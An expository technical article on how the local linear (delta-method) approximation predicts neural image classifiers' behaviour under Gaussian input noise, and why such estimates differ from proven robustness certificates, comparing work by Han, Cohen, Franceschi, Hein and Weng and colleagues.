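# The local linear approximation of neural classifiers under input noise, and its limits in robustness certification

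## Noise, the Jacobian and what a certificate promises

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one number for each class it can choose. Its local linear approximation is the linear function that has the same values and slopes at one chosen input. Researchers use the approximation to work out how small random errors in the input, such as the grain a camera sensor adds to a photograph, affect the classifier's decision. The calculation takes little computation because it needs only the slopes at a single point. The result is exact for a linear classifier but approximate for a neural network, which is not linear, and how reliable the approximation is depends on the use. The most demanding use is robustness certification, which means proving that a decision will stay the same under a stated set of disturbances.

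### Scores, margins and slopes

The input is a vector x of d numbers. An image from the CIFAR-10 dataset, for example, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The network F maps x to C scores, called logits, one for each class, and predicts the class with the largest score. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into probabilities, but it preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same.

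Whether a prediction holds depends on differences between scores. Let t be the predicted class and i a rival. The margin over that rival is

mᵢ(x) = Fₜ(x) − Fᵢ(x),

and the prediction stays at t wherever every margin is positive. With only two classes there is a single margin m, and the inputs where m = 0 form the decision boundary.

The input Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes when one input coordinate changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. It has C rows, one for each score, and d columns, one for each coordinate, which makes 30,720 entries for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network. Row i is the gradient of score i, and row t minus row i is the gradient g of the margin between classes t and i. The margin grows fastest in the direction of g, and its rate of growth in that direction is the length ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g.

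The standard model of input noise adds to x a random vector ε whose coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 produces heavy grain. The survival probability is the chance that the classifier still chooses class t at x + ε. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) call it average-case robustness in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. The direct way to estimate it is to run the network on many noisy copies of the input and count how often it chooses t. For small image networks, Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image before the estimate stabilized. A formula based on J would avoid this computation.

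### From noise in the input to noise in the scores

To first order, calculus gives

F(x + ε) ≈ F(x) + Jε.

The right-hand side is the linear model. The difference between the two sides is the remainder, and for the moment the derivation ignores it. Since ε averages to zero, so does Jε, and the average of the noisy scores is just F(x), the scores of the clean input. For the spread, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, the average of εεᵀ. The covariance of the scores is then the average of (Jε)(Jε)ᵀ. The matrix J is constant and comes outside the average, which leaves

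Cov(scores) = JΣJᵀ.

When the noise is independent across coordinates with the same variance σ² in each, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix and the formula simplifies to σ²JJᵀ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual scores, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances between scores. The covariances matter because a margin is the difference between two scores, so noise that raises both by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged.

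Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, carry out this derivation in a more general setting, where the network's weights are random too. They also note that a linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian, so under the linear model the mean and covariance determine the entire distribution of the scores. Later calculations depend on this result.

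The covariance formula also applies to non-Gaussian noise. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) uses it for noise that is uniform between −β and β in each coordinate. This noise has variance β²/3, so the covariance of two scores is β²/3 times the dot product of their gradients.

*Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) propagates the covariance through the network one layer at a time. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a constant turns Σ into WΣWᵀ exactly, whatever the distribution, so the error comes only from the nonlinear steps between such layers. In many networks, the nonlinear step is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so it introduces an error only when the noise carries its input across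 zero. As long as no unit's input crosses zero, the network's input stays inside one activation region and the linear model is exact. Adams and Venturi make the same observation for the "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

The formula is much older than neural networks. Statisticians call it the delta method and use it to find the variance of a function of an estimate. If an estimate has variance v, a smooth function h of it has variance roughly v times the squared slope of h. *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results* (2023) reports that nobody seems to know for certain when the first paper on the method appeared. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) traces the underlying idea back through Gauss and Lambert to Roger Cotes in 1722, and forward to John Denker and Yann LeCun, who applied it to the outputs of neural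 networks in 1990. The name was in use by 1935, when the probabilist Joseph Doob wrote of the "well-known δ-method". The blog post *Dawn of the δ-method* (2016) quotes that phrase to dispute a journal article that had credited the invention to Robert Dorfman, who wrote in 1938.

The statistical proof behind this method does not carry over to input noise. The proof relies on the noise in an estimate shrinking as the sample grows, because any differentiable function is nearly straight over a small enough range. For input noise, the sensor or the analyst fixes σ, and it does not shrink as more data is collected. The classical theorem therefore does not establish whether the linear model is accurate at σ = 0.25, which depends on the particular network.

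### The two-class case in closed form

For a linear classifier with two classes the survival probability has a simple exact formula. Adding noise changes the margin from m to m + gᵀε. The term gᵀε is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖. The prediction survives when m + gᵀε stays above zero, and the probability of that is

P(survival) = Φ(m / (σ‖g‖)),

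where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

The distance from x to the decision boundary follows from the same two numbers. A perturbation δ changes the margin by gᵀδ, and for a given length ‖δ‖ the largest possible drop is ‖g‖‖δ‖, which occurs when δ points directly against the gradient. The margin therefore cannot reach zero until ‖δ‖ equals

m / ‖g‖,

and a step of exactly that length against the gradient lands on the boundary. This is the ordinary distance from a point to a plane, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that it makes a linear classifier certifiable without further work. Other ways of measuring a perturbation change only the divisor. If an attacker may shift every pixel by up to the same small amount, the limit on that amount is m divided by the sum of the absolute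 values of g's entries, as Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove along with the general case.

The running example has a margin m = 2, a gradient of length ‖g‖ = 4 and a noise level σ = 0.25. The noise gives the margin a standard deviation of σ‖g‖ = 1, so the mean margin is two standard deviations above zero and the survival probability is Φ(2) = 0.977. About one noisy copy in 44 changes class. The boundary lies at distance m/‖g‖ = 0.5 from the input. Doubling the noise level to 0.5 lowers the survival probability to Φ(1) = 0.841 but does not move the boundary.

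The margin alone carries no information about robustness. Multiplying every score by ten raises the margin from 2 to 20 and the gradient's length from 4 to 40, but the survival probability stays at 0.977 and the distance at 0.5. The softmax probability of the winning class does change, rising from 0.88 to almost exactly 1 in the two-class example, although the classifier makes the same decision at every input.

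The two formulas share the ratio m/‖g‖, so for a linear classifier the survival probability p and the distance to the boundary determine each other. The distance is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) build on this link between the error rate under Gaussian noise and the distance to the nearest error in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

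With more than two classes, the prediction survives only if every margin stays positive. The distance to the nearest boundary is still simple to compute, as the smallest of the ratios mᵢ/‖gᵢ‖. The survival probability is harder, because adding up the chances of losing to each rival counts some noisy copies more than once. Suppose the example had two rivals and a 0.977 probability of surviving each one separately. If the two margins have the same gradient, they fail together and the probability of surviving both is still 0.977. If their gradients are at right angles, the failures are independent and the probability is 0.977 squared, or 0.955. Han and colleagues give the general formula, a multivariate Gaussian probability whose covariance matrix depends on the angles between the margins' gradients. They find that these gradients are far from perpendicular in trained networks, so multiplying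 the separate probabilities is unreliable.

### How long the noise is

In high dimensions, Gaussian noise vectors nearly all have about the same length, which pictures in two or three dimensions do not suggest. The squared length of ε is a sum of d squares, each averaging σ², so the length is close to σ√d. For a 3,072-number image and σ = 0.25, this is 0.25 × 55.4, or about 13.9. The standard deviation of the length at this σ is about 0.18 however large d is, so practically all noise vectors in this example are between 13.3 and 14.4 long. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) derives this concentration from the Gaussian annulus theorem and illustrates it with samples in 784 and 196,608 dimensions, the sizes of MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs.

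The noise is small along any one direction chosen in advance. Its component along the gradient is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ = 0.25, and the other 3,071 directions account for nearly all of the noise vector's length. Noise changes a linear classifier's margin only through the component along the gradient. A noise vector 13.9 long, almost 28 times the distance to the boundary, can therefore leave the label unchanged in 97.7 percent of draws.

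The effect grows with dimension. Ford and colleagues point out that the boundary distance implied by a given error rate does not depend on the dimension d, whereas the distance to a typical noisy copy does. In the running example, the boundary is 0.5 away. A typical noisy copy would be 0.43 away in three dimensions, closer than the boundary, and about 97 away for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and noise of equal size in all directions, the length of noise that changes the label with a given small probability is √d times the distance to the boundary, up to constants that depend only on that probability. The running example is consistent with this, since raising the failure rate to 15 percent takes noise about 27 long, which is some 53 times the boundary distance, and √3,072 is about 55.

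In a real network, the full length of the noise matters. The Jacobian describes how the scores change very close to x, but Cohen and colleagues note that a Gaussian in high dimension has almost no mass near its centre. The linear model therefore extrapolates from a point that almost no noisy copy is close to. In a curved network, noise in each of the 3,071 directions perpendicular to the gradient can also change the margin slightly, and the linear model omits the combined effect.

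### Estimates and certificates

Three kinds of statement about robustness are easy to confuse, partly because the same numbers can appear in all of them.

An estimate is a number with no proven bound on its error. If m = 2 and ‖g‖ = 4 come from a neural network rather than a linear classifier, then 0.977 is an estimate of its survival probability and 0.5 is an estimate of its distance to the boundary. Both may be very accurate, but either could also overstate the network's robustness. For example, if the margin falls slightly faster than its initial rate, the true boundary is closer than 0.5, and the calculation would not show this.

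A certificate proves that no perturbation δ shorter than some radius r, the certified radius, changes the prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a classifier as certifiable if a program can return such a radius, greater than zero, for any input. They stress that robustness and certifiability are independent properties. A network trained on heavily distorted data may be very hard to fool but impossible to certify, while a linear classifier with small margins is easy to certify but fragile. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given radius, from conservative ones, which sometimes fail to certify an input that is safe. Neither kind shows that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if the classifier has mislabelled x, the certificate guarantees only that every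 input within the certified radius gets the same wrong label.

A certificate about probability under noise is a proved lower bound on the survival probability, so it limits the share of noisy copies that can fail. One way to obtain such a bound is to count how many noisy copies keep their label. If 9,772 of 10,000 do, the fraction 0.977 is only an estimate, but standard binomial statistics show from the same count that the true survival probability is at least 0.972, with 99.9 percent confidence. The 0.972 describes the classifier under noise, while the confidence level accounts for the risk that the sample was unrepresentative.

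Neither certificate implies the other. A ball of radius 0.5 contains practically none of the noisy copies in the example, since they sit about 13.9 away, so a proof about the ball does not determine the survival probability. A nonlinear network can also have a survival probability of 0.977 or higher even though a region of another class passes within 0.01 of x, if that region is so thin that noise hardly ever lands in it. For linear classifiers, the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) converts a survival probability p into a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for randomized smoothing, in which a classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies.

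### Three views of the linear model

Researchers differ on how to use the linear model in such analyses. Han and colleagues consider it accurate enough to measure a network's robustness to noise, especially when the network's curvature is low. They aim to estimate robustness rather than bound it, in order to understand and debug models.

A second group holds that a guarantee should rely on an approximation only if there is a proved bound on its error. Brau and colleagues argue along these lines and ask for networks with a known limit on how quickly the scores can change, so that a margin converts directly into a certified radius.

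Cohen and colleagues use no local model. They doubt that any practical amount of computation would be enough to analyze a large network's decision boundaries in detail, so they treat the network as a black box, run it on noisy copies of the input (100,000 per image in most of their experiments) and derive the certificate from the counts of its predictions.

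## The view that the linear model is accurate enough

The linear model can be accurate enough even when a network's scores curve a great deal, because the predicted class changes only when noise moves the input across the decision boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat in the region the noise reaches, the formulas for a linear classifier remain approximately correct.

### Nearly flat boundaries

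Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced the √d relation between random and worst-case noise for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended it to curved boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*. Franceschi and colleagues then covered more kinds of noise and defined "nearly flat" with two numbers, γ and η.

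Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest boundary point, and draw the plane that touches the boundary there. Draw two planes parallel to it, one at distance (1 − γ)r from the input and the other at (1 + γ)r. The boundary is locally approximately flat if it stays between these two planes inside a ball of radius η around the input. Under that condition, the length of Gaussian noise that changes the label with probability ε lies between

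(1 − γ) a √d r and (1 + γ) b √d r,

where a and b depend only on ε. For a failure rate of 15 percent, a is 0.44 and b is 2.37.

The condition on η is demanding, because the boundary has to stay flat as far out as the noise reaches. In the running example, where r = 0.5 and d = 3,072, the theorem requires η to be at least 66 at a 15 percent failure rate. The most distant pair of CIFAR-10 images is 55 apart, so the boundary would have to stay between the two planes across the whole space of images. Franceschi and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough, since it need only hold with high probability. They also show almost straight cross-sections of a trained network's boundary, taken along random directions.

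Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard state a similar requirement in terms of curvature. They consider the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. For random noise, its radius must be at least 5dr times a constant no smaller than 1. In the running example, where the boundary is 0.5 away, that is at least 7,680. The requirement depends on the dimension d because the relevant noise reaches a distance of about √d r along the boundary's tangent plane. At a distance s along that plane, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from it by about s²/(2R). The bend is therefore about dr²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2.

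Experiments suggest that trained networks behave as if they met these conditions. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant, 0.72, on a linear classifier that separates the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They used the same constant to predict how much random noise VGG-19, a deep image network, could tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were accurate for every type of uniform noise they tried. They also predicted how coarsely one can round pixel values before the label changes, and found that most images keep their label when each value is rounded to three bits.

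A harder test added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. The theory predicts that the ratio of noise length to boundary distance lies between ½√d and 2√d. Most measured ratios did, but images with many white pixels tolerated more noise than the upper limit allows. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise does not point in a random direction relative to the boundary.

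These results support the scaling with √d better than precise probabilities. The predicted range spans a factor of four, and even doubling σ in the running example lowers the survival probability from 0.977 to 0.841. The theory also assumes that the boundary distance r is known, but for a deep network, Franceschi and colleagues had to estimate it with an attack algorithm.

### Predicting the nearest error from errors under noise

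*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports the reverse test, which uses the error rate in noise to predict the distance to the decision boundary. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1 percent of noisy copies. For a linear classifier, a 1 percent error rate means that the boundary is 2.33σ from the image. They compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error they could find using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss while keeping the total change within a limit.

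They ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images. Most points lay close to the linear prediction. They conclude that the error rates under noise are enough to explain small adversarial perturbations, without assuming an oddly shaped boundary.

Each plotted point was a median over 50 images, and individual images could differ more from the linear prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the class "miniature poodle" would begin at 0.246, and the attack reached it at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024. This does not refute the formula, because the prediction counted only the noisy copies labelled as poodles, but using 0.246 as a safe radius would have overstated the safe distance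 tenfold.

The attack finds an error near the input but cannot rule out a closer one, so the true distance to the nearest error may be shorter than the measured distance. Agreement with the linear formula is therefore good evidence that errors exist at about the predicted distance, but a certificate requires proof that none exist within that distance.

The two networks that departed from the pattern had both undergone adversarial training, which is training on worst-case perturbed inputs. The CIFAR-10 network's errors were farther away than its error rate under noise predicted. The MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did worse than an ordinary network under noise, with accuracy of 78.2 percent compared with 96.9 percent at σ = 0.3. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a violation of linearity, and cite earlier work suggesting that the network learned to threshold its pixels.

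They also prove a related result that assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. If a fraction μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance equals this bound when the error region is a half-space, as it is for a linear classifier, and the five networks they measured came close to it. However, the theorem concerns distances from noisy copies, and it gives only an upper limit on those distances, so it does not guarantee any robustness.

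### Estimating survival against several rivals

The geometric results relate noise to distance. Han and colleagues estimate the survival probability directly, and for a network with many classes they must account for rivals that noise can favour at the same time. Define a standardized margin for each rival,

zᵢ = mᵢ / (σ‖gᵢ‖).

As in the two-class case, dividing the noise term gᵢᵀε by σ‖gᵢ‖ gives a standard Gaussian variable qᵢ, and the prediction survives when qᵢ > −zᵢ for every rival. Because a Gaussian distribution is symmetric, this has the same probability as qᵢ < zᵢ for every rival. The correlation between qᵢ and qⱼ is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and gⱼ. The survival probability is therefore

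P(survival) = Φ_R(z₁, …, z_{C−1}),

where R is the matrix of these cosines and Φ_R is the probability that Gaussian variables with correlation matrix R all fall below the given values.

The correlations are rarely zero because every margin contains the predicted class's score, so noise that lowers this score reduces all the margins together. Even if the gradients of the individual scores were perpendicular and equally long, the gradients of any two margins would meet at 60 degrees, giving a correlation of 0.5. For two rivals that each have a survival probability of 0.977 alone, the joint probability would then be 0.959, slightly above the 0.955 obtained by multiplying the two probabilities.

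The Taylor estimator of Han and colleagues inserts the margins and gradients measured at the clean input into this formula. The multivariate probability has no closed form, so software approximates it by sampling. The sampling takes little computation because the samples have C − 1 dimensions (nine for CIFAR-10) and do not require running the network again.

Han and colleagues also offer a closed-form substitute for Φ_R, 1/(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)), and report that it is close to the multivariate probability on their networks. It can be inaccurate at moderate margins. In the running example, with one rival and z = 2, it gives 0.88 instead of 0.977. Softmax has the same form but uses the raw margins without dividing by σ‖gᵢ‖, so it ignores both the noise level and the gradients. It was the least accurate estimator in their tests.

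The Taylor estimator takes its slopes from the clean input, far from nearly all noisy copies. The second estimator instead fits a line to each margin across the whole noise distribution. It chooses a height c and a slope vector u to minimize the mean squared error,

E[(m(x + ε) − c − uᵀε)²],

where E denotes the average over the noise. Han and colleagues call it the MMSE estimator, for minimum mean squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[m(x + ε)], because ε averages to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

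σ²u = E[m(x + ε) ε],

because the average of εεᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix.

Stein's lemma turns the right-hand side into something easier to interpret. The gradient of the Gaussian density is −ε/σ² times the density itself, so integration by parts gives

E[m(x + ε) ε] = σ² E[∇m(x + ε)], and hence u = E[∇m(x + ε)].

The best-fitting line has the average margin as its height and the average gradient as its slope. The estimator computes both averages over N noisy copies of the input and inserts them into the multivariate formula. Like randomized smoothing, it averages over noise, but it averages scores instead of counting votes for classes.

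### Accuracy and cost

Han and colleagues tested the estimators on four image datasets, with networks that ranged from linear classifiers to vision transformers. They took the true survival probability to be the fraction of 10,000 noisy copies that kept their label. For linear classifiers, the estimators matched it at every σ. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, the MMSE estimator was the most accurate, followed closely by the Taylor estimator. Both became less accurate as σ grew.

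The estimates were useful for comparing images and classes. For instance, they showed that the CIFAR-10 network was much more robust to noise on frogs than on airplanes. The MMSE distributions for each class also closely matched those from sampling. Such comparisons are still useful when each probability has some error, as long as the ranking is roughly right.

The case for speed depends on whether the computer runs the noisy copies one at a time or in batches. Han and colleagues timed the methods both ways on 50 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1, using a ResNet-18 on one graphics processor.

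| Method | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10,000 copies | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Sampling, 1,000 copies | 2 min | 4 s |
| Taylor estimator | 2 s | under 1 s |
| MMSE estimator, 5 copies | 6 s | 2 s |
| MMSE estimator, 100 copies | 1 min 42 s | 6 s |

When copies are processed one at a time, the Taylor estimator is about 600 times as fast as full sampling and the MMSE estimator about 200 times. Processing in batches, which is normal practice, cuts these advantages to about 35 and 17 times. The comparison also depends on the precision required. Sampling 1,000 copies in batches takes 4 seconds and gives a standard error of half a percentage point at a survival probability of 0.977. Using more copies reduces this random error, but a linear model's error remains however precisely the model is computed.

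Han and colleagues timed the MMSE estimator with 5 noisy copies, where they say it has roughly converged, but measured its accuracy with 500. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of copies, processing 500 copies one at a time would take about eight and a half minutes.

Han and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with a penalty λ‖∇F‖² on the size of the network's gradient. With larger values of λ, the MMSE estimator stayed accurate up to higher noise levels, which they attribute to the networks being more locally linear. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images. At its strongest, accuracy fell from 94 to 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 60 percent on CIFAR-100.

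Local linearity may not account for all of this improvement. A network with smaller gradients relative to its margins keeps its survival probability near 1 up to a higher σ. Any estimator that returns a value near 1 then has a small error, even if the network is still curved. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks at equal survival probability instead of equal σ.

### Linearizing one ReLU at a time

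*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer linearization over other approximations. Its method passes a Gaussian distribution through the network layer by layer and linearizes each ReLU at the mean of its input. The ReLU leaves the Gaussian unchanged if that mean is positive and outputs exactly zero if it is negative. By the chain rule, the final covariance is JΣJᵀ, the same as for the linear model of the whole network.

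They prove that for a single ReLU with a one-dimensional Gaussian input, no Gaussian is closer to the true output in total variation distance than the linear approximation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The ReLU sends all negative inputs to zero, so the true output has some probability p₀ of being exactly zero. A Gaussian with nonzero spread gives that value no probability, so its error is at least p₀. When the input mean is positive, p₀ is below one half, and the unchanged input Gaussian has an error of exactly p₀ because it matches the true distribution above zero. When the mean is negative, p₀ exceeds one half, and a fixed output of zero has a smaller error, 1 − p₀.

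The best Gaussian approximation can still be poor. If the input has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, its total variation error is 0.46. The true output has mean 0.45, whereas the linearized output has mean 0.1. A later layer that sums many such outputs also sums the differences in their means, which total variation at a single unit does not measure.

The theorem also does not automatically extend from one unit to a network. The linear model is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so the error in the scores' distribution is at most the probability that at least one unit switches. This bound becomes useless in a large network. If 1,000 independent units each switch with probability 0.01, at least one will almost certainly switch.

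Petersen and colleagues therefore rely on experiments for whole networks. On small networks trained to classify iris flowers, they compared linearization with moment matching, which chooses a Gaussian with approximately the correct mean and covariance after each layer. With four ReLU layers and σ = 10, the linearized distribution overlapped the true one by 76 percent, compared with 70 percent for moment matching, but the linearized scores had about twice the correct standard deviation. With only one ReLU layer, moment matching was better, with 90 percent overlap compared with 86 percent for linearization.

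Their test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is the clearest numerical support for the linear model. For 500 images, they compared the predicted probabilities of all ten classes under noise with the class frequencies in 5,000 noisy copies. The error in the survival probability cannot exceed the total variation distance between the predicted and observed distributions.

| Noise level σ | Average distance | Standard deviation across images |
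|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.111 |

An average error below 4 percentage points is good enough for many uses. But the error grows about fiftyfold as the noise grows tenfold, and the test covers noise only up to σ = 0.1. The standard deviation of the error is at least three times the average at every noise level tested, so a minority of images account for much of the error. A certificate has to hold for those images too, and the average does not show which images they are.

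### The error bound and its correction

Han and colleagues also derive a bound on the Taylor estimator's error, which would make it more than an unproved estimate. They consider margins that are exactly quadratic,

mᵢ(x + ε) = mᵢ + gᵢᵀε + εᵀAᵢε,

where the curvature term εᵀAᵢε is never negative. Let λᵢ be the largest eigenvalue of Aᵢ, which measures the strongest curvature in any direction. They give each noise coordinate variance s²/d, so that the noise vector has length close to s. In the notation used so far, s = σ√d. Their bound is

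k s^{C−1} × the product of λᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ over all rivals,

where k is the peak height of the multivariate Gaussian density with correlation matrix R. The proof contains two mistakes.

One mistake is in how the proof combines the rivals. The linear model is wrong about a noisy copy if it gets the sign of even one decisive margin wrong. The region where it is wrong is therefore contained in a union of strips, one for each rival, and the probability of that region is at most the sum of the strips' probabilities. The proof instead computes the probability that a noisy copy lies in every strip at once, which produces a product. If one rival's margin is exactly linear, its λᵢ is zero and so is the whole product. The bound then implies that the estimate is perfect, even though the other rivals' margins may be strongly curved.

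The other mistake is in the scale of the noise. Each coordinate of the noise has variance s²/d, so the linear term gᵢᵀε has standard deviation s‖gᵢ‖/√d. The proof divides this term by s‖gᵢ‖ and assumes the result has variance 1, when its variance is 1/d. This understates the peak density of each margin by a factor of √d.

Both can be repaired in a few steps. The linear model misjudges margin i only if mᵢ + gᵢᵀε lies between −εᵀAᵢε and 0. The curvature term is at most λᵢ‖ε‖², or about λᵢdσ², apart from a negligible chance of unusually long noise. The linear margin is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖gᵢ‖, so its density never exceeds 1/(√(2π) σ‖gᵢ‖). Multiplying the width of the strip by this density and adding over the rivals gives the corrected bound,

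error ≤ (dσ/√(2π)) × the sum of λᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ over all rivals.

With a single rival, the corrected bound is √d times the original. In the running example, suppose the margin has a curvature of 0.005 in every direction. The curvature term then adds about 0.005 × 192 = 0.96 to the margin, and the true survival probability is Φ(2.96) = 0.998. The Taylor estimator gives 0.977, an error of 0.021. This error exceeds the original bound of 0.007, so that bound fails. The corrected bound of 0.38 is valid but very loose.

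Here the Taylor estimator underestimates robustness, because the assumed curvature can only raise the margins. If the curvature has the opposite sign, the same derivation gives the same bound, but the estimator overestimates robustness. With a curvature of −0.005 in every direction, the average margin falls to 1.04 and the true survival probability to 0.85, while the Taylor estimator still returns 0.977.

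The MMSE estimator corrects for this, since its height is the average margin of 1.04. Han and colleagues' bound for it replaces λᵢ with the difference between the largest and the average eigenvalue, and its proof contains the same two mistakes. Their conclusion that averaging helps still holds in this example. The squared length of the noise varies by about 2.6 percent from copy to copy, so evenly spread curvature shifts the margin by nearly the same amount each time, and the average includes that shift.

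The correction does not affect the estimators or the experiments, because neither uses the bound, but it does change the theoretical guarantee. For a ten-class network, halving the noise divides the original bound by 512 but the corrected one only by 2. Additional classes now add to the error bound instead of reducing it by multiplication, and the bound depends explicitly on the dimension d. To guarantee an error below one percentage point in the running example, the curvature would have to be below about 0.00013 in every direction.

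## Bounding the error through slope and curvature

The corrected error bound for the Taylor estimator requires a limit on the margin's curvature. Han and colleagues have one only because they assume that the margin is exactly quadratic, and a trained network comes with no such limit. Researchers who want a guarantee must therefore first prove a limit on the margin's slope or curvature that holds at every point an allowed perturbation can reach.

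### Dividing by the steepest slope in the ball

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove the basic result for slopes. Follow the straight line from x to x + δ. The margin at the far end is the margin at x plus all the change along the way:

m(x + δ) = m + ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tδ)ᵀδ dt.

At each point of the line, the integrand is at least −‖∇m(x + tδ)‖‖δ‖, the value it takes when δ points directly against the gradient there. Let L(R) be the length of the longest margin gradient anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. This is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. If ‖δ‖ is at most R, the whole line lies inside the ball, so

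m(x + δ) ≥ m − L(R)‖δ‖.

The prediction cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, so the certified radius is the smaller of m/L(R) and R. Enlarging the ball raises the cap R but may also increase L(R), which lowers m/L(R). The certified radius is therefore largest when R = m/L(R). With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each rival.

The linear estimate, m/‖g‖, differs from the certificate only in the denominator. Since x lies in the ball, L(R) is at least ‖g‖, so the certificate never exceeds the linear estimate. If the gradient in the running example stays shorter than 5 everywhere within 0.4 of the input, the certified radius is 2/5 = 0.4, compared with the linear estimate of 0.5. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere and the certificate equals the true distance.

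L(R) is hard to find because a ball in 3,072 dimensions is too large to search. Hein and Andriushchenko instead bound L(R) for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU, whose slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the network's input moves by at most R, the input to a hidden unit with weight vector u moves by at most R‖u‖, so the unit's slope lies between its values at the two ends of that range. Inserting the least favourable value into every term of the squared gradient length gives an upper bound on L(R). This bound is proven but pessimistic, since the least favourable values usually cannot all occur at the same point.

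A simpler option is a global Lipschitz constant, which bounds the slope over all inputs. For one hidden layer, it is at most the norm of the hidden weight matrix times the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights. (The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector.) A program computes this bound once and reuses it for every image. But Hein and Andriushchenko point out that a good classifier should be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes. These sharp transitions determine the global constant, even for images far from them. In their tests, the radius certified with the global constant averaged between 13 and 69 percent of the radius certified with local bounds, depending on the dataset and the training method.

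The computation required for the local calculation grows quickly with depth, because it has to treat nearly every path through the network separately. Hein and Andriushchenko left tight bounds for deep networks as an open problem.

### CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends the theorem to ReLU networks and proposes a way to apply it to networks of any size. Its score, CLEVER, replaces the proved limit on L(R) with a statistical estimate.

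The method draws 500 batches of 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around the image, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. The true L(R) is probably larger than all 500 maxima, so the method extrapolates using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. By a classical theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches any distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. Gradient lengths in the ball are also bounded above, so Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as their estimate of L(R). The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

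A standard goodness-of-fit test failed to reject the fitted curves for nearly all images. On three ImageNet networks, the average score was smaller than the average perturbation that a strong attack needed, as a lower bound should be. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.47 and the average perturbation 0.60 on Inception-v3, compared with 0.30 and 0.65 on ResNet-50.

However, averages can hide failures on single images. If an attack changes the label at distance 0.3, any score above 0.3 is wrong as a lower bound. The score exceeded the attack distance for at most 4 percent of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, but for 15 to 25 percent on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was slight in these cases. Such small errors matter little for comparing networks, but they disqualify the score as a certificate. A stronger attack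 could only have raised the failure rate.

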